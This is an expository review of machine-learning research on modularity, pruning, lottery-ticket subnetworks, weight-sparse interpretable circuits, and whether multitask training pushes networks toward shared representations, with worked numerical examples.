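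Under a fixed goal, evolution typically produced a compact circuit with no separate parts (10 gates in the paper's example). Under alternating goals, it produced an 11-gate circuit with three modules, two for the XORs and one that switched between AND and OR. Because the modular circuit was larger, a preference for the smallest circuit would have favoured the non-modular one.

Alternating goals also made evolution faster, especially for hard goals. A goal that took 100 times as long to reach as another when goals were fixed took only about four times as long when they alternated. When the changing goals shared no sub-problems, evolution usually produced no modules and was rarely faster.

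Modularity declines when goals stop varying, as Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) report in their review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*. Even networks that started out modular quickly became less so under a fixed goal. Kashtan and colleagues explain that two modules can be connected in so many ways that at least one of those connections almost always improves the score.

They also built a model simple enough to solve exactly. A matrix A turns inputs V into outputs, which should match the targets U. Its fitness is

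$$F(A) = F_0 - \varepsilon\,\|A\|^2 - \|AV-U\|^2$$

where F<sub>0</sub> is a constant and ε is small. The matrix changes in the direction that raises fitness fastest. The penalty on A has the same form as weight decay, so this is effectively a linear network trained by gradient descent.

Suppose the first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and the second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1).

| Rows of A | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Sum of squares |
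|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1), correct | (1, −1), correct | 2 |
| (½, ½) and (½, ½) | (1, 1), correct | (0, 0), wrong | 1 |
| (½, −½) and (−½, ½) | (0, 0), wrong | (1, −1), correct | 1 |

The first matrix is modular because each output depends only on its own input. Under a single goal, a mixed matrix is better because its penalty is half as large. Alternating between the goals leads to the modular matrix, because it is the only one that meets both goals. If the goals then stop alternating, the matrix drifts back towards a mixed one, but slowly when the penalty is small. When ε is 0.01, the matrix adapts to a new goal about 200 times as fast as it drifts.

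When the goals alternate very quickly, the model behaves as if both applied at once, so training on both examples together would give the same modular matrix without any alternation. But for the logic circuits, a larger training set could not replace the changing goals, because no fixed circuit can satisfy both the AND goal and the OR goal.

### Connections that cost something

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modules without changing the goal. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, the algorithm selected networks only for correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, which is the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. It applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

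| Median result, unless stated | Correct answers only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Images classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

The OR version asks whether either half contains an object. The last two rows cover only networks that had solved the first goal perfectly, so fewer starting errors don't explain why the modular networks adapted faster. However, the connection cost still applied after the goal changed, so some of the speed may have come from that cost and not from the modules.

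The part of a modular network that checks the left half of the image is specialised, since it is no use for the right half. But when the goal changes from AND to OR, the network can keep both parts and change only how it combines their answers. Specialised parts can therefore make the whole network more general across tasks.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found networks that solved the task perfectly across the whole range, which helps explain why selecting for correct answers alone doesn't produce modules. Among these perfect networks, the ones with the lowest connection cost were modular. The connection cost therefore helps select among solutions that already fit the data, much as weight decay does in modular addition.

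However, whether a penalty encourages modules depends on its type. In the matrix example, the penalty on squared weights favours the mixed matrix, which has four small weights, while a penalty on each connection would favour the modular matrix, which has only two weights. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so we can't assume that it encourages modules as a penalty on connections does.

Not all of the increase in Q reflects a division of labour. The connection cost also raised modularity, though less, on a task that doesn't divide into parts, which was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Even random networks tended to be more modular when their connection costs were lower. But without a connection cost, networks didn't become modular even when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one.

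### Better solutions that evolution misses

A modular network can be better than competing networks without replacing them. Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) studied this in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, using simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. Each network had to restore a target pattern of active genes after random disturbances. After 500 generations, the researchers added a second target that kept the same values for five genes and reversed them for the other five. Connections between these two groups can then interfere, because one group has to change while the other stays the same.

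From each of 40 runs, the researchers took a network that was among the fittest but had low modularity, and removed every connection between the two groups. This made 24 of the 40 networks fitter. In one example, removing 20% of the connections raised fitness from 0.9472 to 0.9502. The runs had not produced these fitter networks, even though fitness usually rose steadily as the researchers deleted the connections one by one, and the algorithm's mutation rule favoured such deletions.

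Qin and colleagues have no full explanation. They suspect noise, because each generation faced a new random set of 75 disturbances, which could hide a small improvement. But removing the noise by keeping the same disturbances throughout a run lowered the average Q from 0.34 to 0.29, apparently because the networks got stuck where no small change made a difference. Greedier selection, which carried the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation, also reduced modularity, with Q falling from 0.34 to 0.27.

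How networks change can matter as much as how they are scored. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* finds that, when the goal is modular, mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number produce modular networks, while mutations that add a random number don't. With multiplication, a connection close to zero tends to stay there. Gradient descent had a similar effect on the two squared weights described at the start. The one that grew more slowly was still near zero when training ended.

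Selection for accuracy may also limit how modular networks become. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved networks to predict a chaotic system. Modularity settled into a narrow middle range while connection cost fell. Evolution adjusted only five general settings, such as network size, and the wiring was random, so the result doesn't show that the networks had modules with separate jobs.

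### Clusters in trained networks

Gradient descent usually leaves every connection in place. Modules in an ordinary trained network would therefore be groups of neurons with strong weights inside and weak weights between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such groups in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They divided each network into 12 groups and scored the division by its *normalised cut*:

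$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

W is the total weight of the connections between group X<sub>i</sub> and the rest of the network, ignoring signs. To get vol, add up the weights of each neuron's connections, then sum these totals over the group. A lower score means clearer clusters. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29, when joined by one connection, and 0.67 when joined by three. Twelve equal groups in a network with no structure would score about 11, and the untrained fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

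A few very large weights can create clusters by accident, so the researchers compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

Small fully connected networks trained on pictures of digits or clothing generally had clearer clusters than before training. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, often had clearer clusters than all 50 copies with shuffled weights. Weight decay also made clusters clearer than before training, but it made the networks less clustered relative to their shuffled copies. Its effect therefore seems to come more from the mix of large and small weights than from their arrangement.

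Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 became more clustered than an untrained one only when the researchers also removed most of its weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that trained networks are still mostly a single block, though less so than untrained or shuffled ones. In its experiments, five of ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than all their shuffled copies.

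Filan and colleagues also tried a task that, like the retina task, can be divided into a left and a right half. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the label was the last digit of their sum, so 7 and 8 gave 5. For comparison, they used images in which both digits were the same and the label was that digit. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered than the comparison networks relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. Under gradient descent, a task that can be divided therefore seems to favour separate parts only weakly.

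The researchers produced clearer clusters by adding a penalty that favours them, or by strengthening the initial weights within chosen groups and weakening those between groups. In fully connected networks, accuracy fell only slightly. This resembles the retina task, where modular networks could perform perfectly but selection for correct answers alone rarely produced them.

### From clusters to functions

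A cluster of weights may not perform a distinct function. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for functions directly, by keeping a network's trained weights fixed and learning a mask that selects the weights needed for one function. For example, if a network has learned to add and multiply, a mask can pick out the weights it needs for addition.

Csordás and colleagues found that common kinds of network fail to reuse such parts. If a network learns the same operation separately for each place it is needed, each copy is specialised. Each copy learns from only some of the examples, so it may fail on inputs that another copy would handle.

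Even when a network is built in separate parts, the parts may not specialise. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and colleagues (2021) joined two dense sub-networks that had to communicate to solve a task. The sub-networks took on separate functions only when they shared extremely few connections. Even a moderate number of connections caused their functions to mix. Three measures of specialisation gave broadly the same result.

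The parts of a modular network can also be general. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) reviews networks that repeat one module, with the same weights, in many places. Such a module tends to become a generalist that takes on different roles depending on its input. If copies of one module control all of a robot's limbs, for example, the copy at a damaged limb may be able to switch to a new role. Networks of experts with fixed jobs are modular too, so a network's modularity doesn't show how specialised its modules are.

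### The same picture from two networks

Two networks can give identical answers to every possible input and still differ greatly inside. Take the function that turns both 3 and −3 into 3. One way to write it is c|x|, with c = 1. Another is

$$a\max(0,x) + b\max(0,-x)$$

with a = b = 1. If c changes to 2, the outputs for 3 and −3 both become 6, so the function is still symmetric. If only a changes to 2, the output for 3 becomes 6 but the output for −3 stays at 3. The second version stores the same rule twice, once for each side.

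Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce what they call a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network splits a single concept into separate copies, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. Ideally, a network would represent each concept once and keep independent concepts separate.

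The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site produced mutated versions of the networks behind them. The site set no overall target, so people could follow whatever looked promising. One line of descent led to an image of a roughly symmetric skull.

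Kumar and colleagues rewrote the Picbreeder skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it with gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical. Because the input is only a position, every neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output.

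In a *weight sweep*, the researchers varied one weight and redrew the picture at each value. Varying some weights in the Picbreeder network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stayed orderly. Varying weights in the trained network distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. The researchers chose published examples that were representative but showed both networks at their best. They released all the sweeps so that others could check.

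The trained network might contain the same orderly features spread across many neurons, where examining neurons one at a time would miss them. Kumar and colleagues tested this by examining combinations of neurons and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder skull varied in meaningful ways. They got similar results for two other images and with trained networks using standard ReLU neurons.

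The cause of the difference is less clear. People at Picbreeder repeatedly chose among mutated images, which favoured networks whose mutations gave attractive results. The training run had no such selection, so it isn't surprising that small changes ruined its picture. Picbreeder's networks also started small and grew, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the lack of a fixed target mattered more than the choice of evolution over gradient descent. The result also fits the experiments with logic circuits, in which separate parts formed when the goals changed but not when the goal was fixed.

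These tiny networks each draw a single picture. Both skull networks draw every position correctly, so the comparison shows a difference in how well they could be changed, not in how well they generalise to new inputs. The researchers suggest training one network to draw many skulls, which might lead it to represent symmetry only once, but they accept that more examples might produce more fractured parts.

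The evidence for large language models is much thinner. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but always answered ten when adding three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that it used different procedures for different objects. It could also have used a single procedure that was unreliable when the words changed. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but that doesn't show whether its procedure had become unified or only covered more cases.

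Feucht and colleagues found neurons in a later model, Llama-3.1-8B, that do addition with months and hours as well as plain numbers, which suggests that these kinds of addition share at least some neurons.

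## Pruning: how much of a trained network its skills need

*Pruning* means removing weights or units from a trained network. Researchers usually then check what the network can still do, which can show how much of it a skill needs. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) notes that pruning can often remove more than 90% of the weights without reducing accuracy. A rule takes less storage than a large memorised table, so a network that survives heavy pruning may have learned something general, though it need not have.

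### The lottery ticket experiment

*Magnitude pruning* removes the weights closest to zero. If researchers then give the remaining connections new random weights and train again, the small network usually does worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin tried reusing the original initial weights:

1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest weights permanently to zero.
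4. Return the remaining weights to their initial values, which is called *rewinding*.
5. Train this smaller network on the same data.

With four invented weights, of which half survive, the steps look like this:

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After training | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.05 |
| After pruning | 0.9 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| After rewinding | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

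They usually repeated the cycle, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time. This leaves about 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen.

Their first network had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. When pruned to 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6%, it still did about as well as the full network. On CIFAR-10 photographs, pruning raised the accuracy of small convolutional networks by up to 3.5 percentage points. The initial weights also mattered. When the researchers kept the same 21% of connections in the digit network but drew new random weights, training took 2.5 times as long and accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

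Frankle and Carbin called the successful subnetworks *winning tickets*. Their *lottery ticket hypothesis* is that a large, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can be trained alone to match the full network's accuracy without needing more training steps.

### Did training find the subnetwork?

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork, but they did not test this. If they were right, ordinary training would find a compact solution inside a large network. The experiment shows only that the subnetwork can learn the task when trained alone. Its final weights may differ from the ones the same connections had in the full network, as a comment under the essay *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* notes.

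The original result also failed on larger image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, rewound it to its initial weights and retrained it. The pruned network reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and hardly better than the same connections with new random weights (73.4%) or a randomly chosen subnetwork (73.1%). Rewinding to a point about 5% of the way through training solved the problem. This suggests that in larger networks, the useful starting weights come partly from early training.

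Frankle and colleagues found that very sparse subnetworks reached full accuracy only when the order of the training data no longer made much difference to the outcome. They trained two copies of each subnetwork with the data in different orders, then tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between those of the two trained copies. For subnetworks that reached full accuracy, the error did not rise along the line.

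Which connections a pruning method keeps may depend little on the task. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) used images with random labels and scrambled pixels to decide which connections to keep, then trained the resulting subnetworks on the real data. They did as well as subnetworks chosen with the real data.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that, even before training, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well with its random weights unchanged. Suppose four parallel connections between two neurons have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Pruning all but the 1 and the 4 gives a total weight of 5, and other choices give any whole number from 0 to 15. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* uses a similar example to argue that pruning itself does much of the optimisation.

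This objection is weaker for magnitude pruning without retraining. That method keeps the weights that training made large, so if the network still works right after pruning, most of its ability must come from training.

### Memorised labels can survive too

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so mislabelled examples show how pruning affects memorised answers. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, repeatedly pruned and retrained image classifiers on data with some random labels. With more than about 10% of its weights left, a pruned 20-layer network fitted the wrong labels slightly better than the unpruned network did. Its loss on those labels rose only after further pruning.

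At the level of pruning that gave the best accuracy, another network, VGG-16, fitted the correct labels much better than the wrong ones. The difference in loss between the two groups was 1.38 to 2.97, up from 0.03 to 0.13 before pruning. Test accuracy improved by 5.2 points when 15% of the labels were wrong and by 34.6 points when 60% were. Heavy pruning therefore removed the memorised wrong labels before the general pattern. But the network was retrained after every round of pruning, so this shows what a smaller network can learn but doesn't show which weights originally stored the wrong labels.

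Smaller size also doesn't explain all the benefits of pruning. Jin and colleagues gave an unpruned VGG-16 the same extra training on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data as the pruned versions. The unpruned network did as well as the pruned ones until they had less than about 1% of their weights left.

A rough calculation suggests that Frankle and Carbin's digit network could memorise every training label with only 21% of its weights. Storing one of ten labels for each of 60,000 handwritten digits takes about 200,000 bits. The full network could hold about 960,000 bits if each weight can store 3.6 bits, as Morris and colleagues estimated for language models. A network pruned to 21% of its weights could therefore still be a lookup table, but one pruned to 3.6% of its weights probably could not. This agrees with a test in *SNIP* (2018), in which a digit classifier with 99% of its weights removed could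 learn the true labels but not random ones.

Even very sparse networks can memorise in some settings. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows that at a certain high level of pruning, a network can still bring its training loss close to zero by memorising noise, while doing no better than chance on new data.

We learn more by comparing two solutions to the same task than by measuring how far one network can shrink. In the two cases below, the general solution was the more compact one. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking on sparse parity, where the answer depends on only a few bits of a long string. At first a dense subnetwork controlled the answers and generalised poorly, but a sparse one took over when the network began to generalise. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning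 in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that training on random labels produces weight matrices of higher rank than training on true labels, so the matrices from random labels take more independent patterns to describe.

### Facts and in-context learning

Pruning affects different abilities of language models at different rates. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared how pruning affects recall of facts from training and use of information in the prompt. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, mainly using SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original but doesn't retrain the model.

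The table shows the highest level of pruning they tested at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the full models' accuracy.

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Recall facts, two sets of questions | 30% and 40% |
| Find the answer in a supplied text, two sets | 50% and 60% |
| Use a supplied text that contradicts the real facts | 70% |
| Learn a linear classifier from 32 examples | 60% |
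| Learn a small neural network's rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learn a decision tree from 32 examples | 70% |

The contradictory texts matter because a model cannot answer questions about them from memory. The classifiers were random functions of four numbers, so knowledge from training helped little there either. Making the linear task harder did not change the result.

Jin and colleagues found the same difference between OPT models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced accuracy at recalling facts by more than 5%. When the answer was in a supplied text, accuracy fell by no more than 5% even with 6.7 billion parameters.

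They suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while one small, shared procedure may handle many kinds of in-context learning. This resembles the efficiency argument for modular addition. The explanation is plausible, but they did not identify the shared procedure or show that the same weights perform all these tasks.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that facts depend on specialised parts of a model in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated how sharply the loss curves when the weights change in different directions, averaged over a large sample of text. A direction that helps the model recite only one passage has little effect on the loss for most texts, so its average curvature is lower than that of a direction the model uses for many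 texts.

Removing the low-curvature directions from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, sharply reduced its recitation of memorised passages. It also impaired fact recall and arithmetic, but logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text held up well. The damage to arithmetic fits the evidence that language models add numbers with many partial rules.

### What newer models lose

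*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that pruning degrades factual question answering more abruptly than reasoning. The larger, older models in the study kept most of their reasoning performance until they had lost 50–60% of their weights. The newer, smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini declined sooner, perhaps because small models trained on more data have fewer redundant weights.

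A pruned network may retain a fact even when it answers a question about it wrongly. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. Its accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English but by 21.3 points in Swahili. For 39% of the Swahili questions that the full model had answered correctly in both open and multiple-choice form, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer but still chose it from a list.

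Among such answers in all the languages tested, the correct first token typically ranked third or fourth in probability. When Wen and colleagues always took the most probable token, pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when they sampled ten answers and checked whether any was correct, the success rate barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Jin and colleagues had counted only the most probable answer in their 2023 experiments, so some of the facts their models appeared to lose may have remained in the weights. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer as well.

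Pruning can also leave reasoning intact but make it unusable. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) finds that pruned models trained to write out long reasoning sometimes reach the correct answer but then repeat themselves without giving it as their final answer.

*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang and Lange, 2026) tested pruned models on smart-home commands and found that they lost specific details before the general intention. A model might still correctly choose to dim a light, for example, but pick the wrong lamp. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, tolerated much more pruning than ordinary models.

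### Cutting out one skill

If each skill had its own neurons, developers could make a specialised model by keeping the neurons for the skills it needs and deleting the rest. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether this works, and whether a network can learn a narrow skill without broader training.

The researchers used a parity task with 64 bits. In each of four simple tasks, a network had to determine whether the number of ones in a particular group of four bits was odd. In a composite task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those bits together. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within two billion examples. When the simple tasks were mixed in, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, mostly within 200 million examples, even though it made up only a fifth of the examples.

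This is partly because there are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four simple tasks can combine their answers instead of finding all 16 positions at once. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and note that developers can train many useful specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, on narrow data alone.

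Separating skills after training was also difficult. The researchers trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks and their simpler parts, then pruned the neurons that mattered least for one composite task. They pruned as many as they could while still being able to restore that skill with brief retraining. This retraining often partly restored the other skill too, though the result varied between networks.

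A penalty on whole neurons separated the skills better:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. Suppose a network can use either one neuron with a norm of 1 or two neurons with norms of 0.71 each. Weight decay penalises both options about equally, because the sum of squares is about 1 either way. This penalty adds the norms without squaring them, which gives 1 for the single neuron and 1.42 for the pair, so it favours concentrating a skill in fewer neurons. After further training with the penalty on one composite task, the researchers could remove more neurons, and brief retraining no longer restored the other skill.

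They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, to predict only Python code. With the same model size and amount of new data, pruning followed by retraining gave better results than training a small model from scratch, even when the small model learned from a larger model's predictions. But after enough retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. The general model was a useful starting point, but its knowledge of Python did not appear to be stored in a separate set of neurons.

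The researchers did not test what else the pruned model could do, so it is unclear how specialised it had become. They also used a simple method for choosing what to remove, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Training can also force a network to use few connections from the start, much as connection costs did in evolved networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

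For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark needed only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string.

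Making a model sparser without changing its size reduced its capability. Making it larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same increased its capability and made its circuits smaller. However, sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such models are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

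A small circuit can still implement a heuristic. One of the sparse models had the task of closing a list with either one bracket or two. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and output two brackets if the average was high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model closes the nested list correctly. The same two among 40 tokens average 0.05, so the model incorrectly closes the list with one bracket.

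Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full sparse model. They could also fool the model by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so sparsity made the heuristic easier to find but did not cause it.

The successful prediction is good evidence that this circuit reflects what the model does, but some circuits found this way may not. The essay *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits can differ from the model's real computation.

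The surviving parts of an ordinary language model can also contain many heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues found in the few neurons that Llama3-8B needs for arithmetic.

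## Training on many tasks: shared representations and generalist models

Most of the networks described so far learned one task, and a partial rule was often enough for it. Some researchers argue that a network that has to do many tasks with the same weights can't have a separate trick for each, so it must learn what the tasks have in common. Their argument depends on the claims that only a few internal representations can serve many tasks and that one general procedure takes up less of a network's capacity than many special ones.

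### Fewer representations for more tasks

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes from that input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that training on more tasks should leave fewer possible solutions, because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. They call this the *multitask scaling hypothesis*.

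Suppose objects differ in colour, shape and size, and a representation can keep or drop each property. There are eight possible combinations. Four let the network report colour, two let it report both colour and shape, and only one lets it report all three.

The counting argument is sound, since any representation that serves three tasks also serves any two of them. But a second task about colour would not rule out any more representations. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) accordingly argues that convergence depends on whether the tasks together cover the underlying data. The counting argument also doesn't show that tasks will share a representation. A network could store colour three times, once for each task that needs it, and still get everything right. Ruling that out requires assuming that the network has limited space or that training favours simple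 solutions.

Huh and colleagues favor simplicity as the explanation. They expect larger networks to converge more, because larger networks can represent the best solution and, in their view, have a stronger simplicity bias. This conflicts somewhat with the claim that limited capacity forces tasks to share.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more image tasks had more similar representations, but the models also differed in architecture, data and training objective. The paper also compared language models with vision models, using pictures and their captions. For each picture, it measured the overlap between the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten pictures whose captions were most similar to its own according to the language model. Better language models matched vision models more closely,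 but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

Even that overlap may reflect only broad categories. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, two models can agree on the nearest match for a picture of a car because there is only one other car. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Scores between two vision models or two language models did not fall this way.

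### When one procedure is cheaper

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies the argument about limited room to one kind of general procedure, a network that searches for a good action each time it runs. For example, a list of every turn through a long maze takes more bits than a short program that can solve any maze, so pressure towards short descriptions could produce a general maze solver even if the training data contained only one maze.

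They also give a simple model of what happens as situations become more varied. Training has a fixed budget P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x). The rest of the budget goes into special rules, divided among N situations that each need a completely different policy. The total for each situation is

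$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², both invented. The best division of the budget is then:

| Situations | Bits from special rules | Bits from search | Total | Total with special rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search contributes almost nothing with ten situations and everything with 1,000. This result depends heavily on assuming that the situations share no useful rules. If a rule tuned for one situation also helps in others, special rules remain worthwhile for longer as the number of situations grows.

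Hubinger and colleagues also describe pressures toward specialised solutions. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a procedure that helps only once most of it is in place. A limit on running time favours rules worked out in advance. Language models that add numbers in a single pass face such a limit, and they rely on many partial rules.

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, tested whether limiting a network's capacity leads it to learn a general rule. They trained transformers of four sizes on one-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest network, with 1,460 parameters, solved the missing problems in all 40 attempts. The other three, with 5,260 to 10.6 million parameters, learned every training problem but never solved a missing one.

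This matches the prediction, but the rule was very narrow. On problems with numbers up to 19, the smallest network got none of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. Barron and White also reported each network's best result during training, on a test that included the missing problems. This makes the smallest network's results look better, but it can't explain why the others always failed. Networks also don't need to be short of capacity to learn a rule, since the transformer that learned modular addition could probably have stored the whole table easily.

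The effect disappeared when the networks also had to learn 50 capital cities. None of them solved the problems left out of training, and the smallest did badly even on the arithmetic it had trained on. Learning the capitals uses some of a network's capacity but has nothing in common with arithmetic, so adding this kind of task does not push a network toward a shared rule.

A network's capacity may affect which solution it learns partly by changing how fast it memorises. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that memorisation time depends on how much of the network's capacity the data fill. Larger networks memorise the same data faster, which leaves less time for a slower general solution to form first.

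Languages are a better test of sharing because they do have much in common. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with up to eight billion parameters. They described the loss on each language by

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in the language in question. The other symbols are fitted constants. The value of φ was 0.11, so more languages require a larger model. The value of ψ was −0.04, so the model needs slightly less text in each language when it can also learn from others.

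Under this formula, a model with 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text can cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. Each language then needs 32% less text. If each language needed its own part of the network, the model would need four times the parameters. This is good evidence that one network can reuse much of what it learns.

Sharing can also hurt performance. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on two languages in equal parts with models trained on only one. On average, the two-language models needed somewhat more than twice as much text in total to reach the same loss on the target language, so adding the second language was slightly harmful on balance. The harm was greater when the two languages used different scripts.

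### Seven tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the multitask hypothesis in an artificial world where every task depends on the same hidden facts. The world is a flat map of 5,075 real cities. A small transformer never receives their coordinates, only random identification numbers and the answers to questions about them. There are seven kinds of question:

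- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the angle formed by three cities
- the area of a triangle of cities
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether a city lies inside such a shape
- whether two lines between cities cross

Park compared the networks' representations using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures, from 0 to 1, how far two networks agree on which cities are similar to each other. The similarity was as low as 0.48 between networks trained on one task each, even excluding the crossing task, which no network learned alone. It was always above 0.84 between networks trained on two tasks each. Networks with no task in common also became more alike, and their average similarity levelled off at about 0.85 with two or three tasks.

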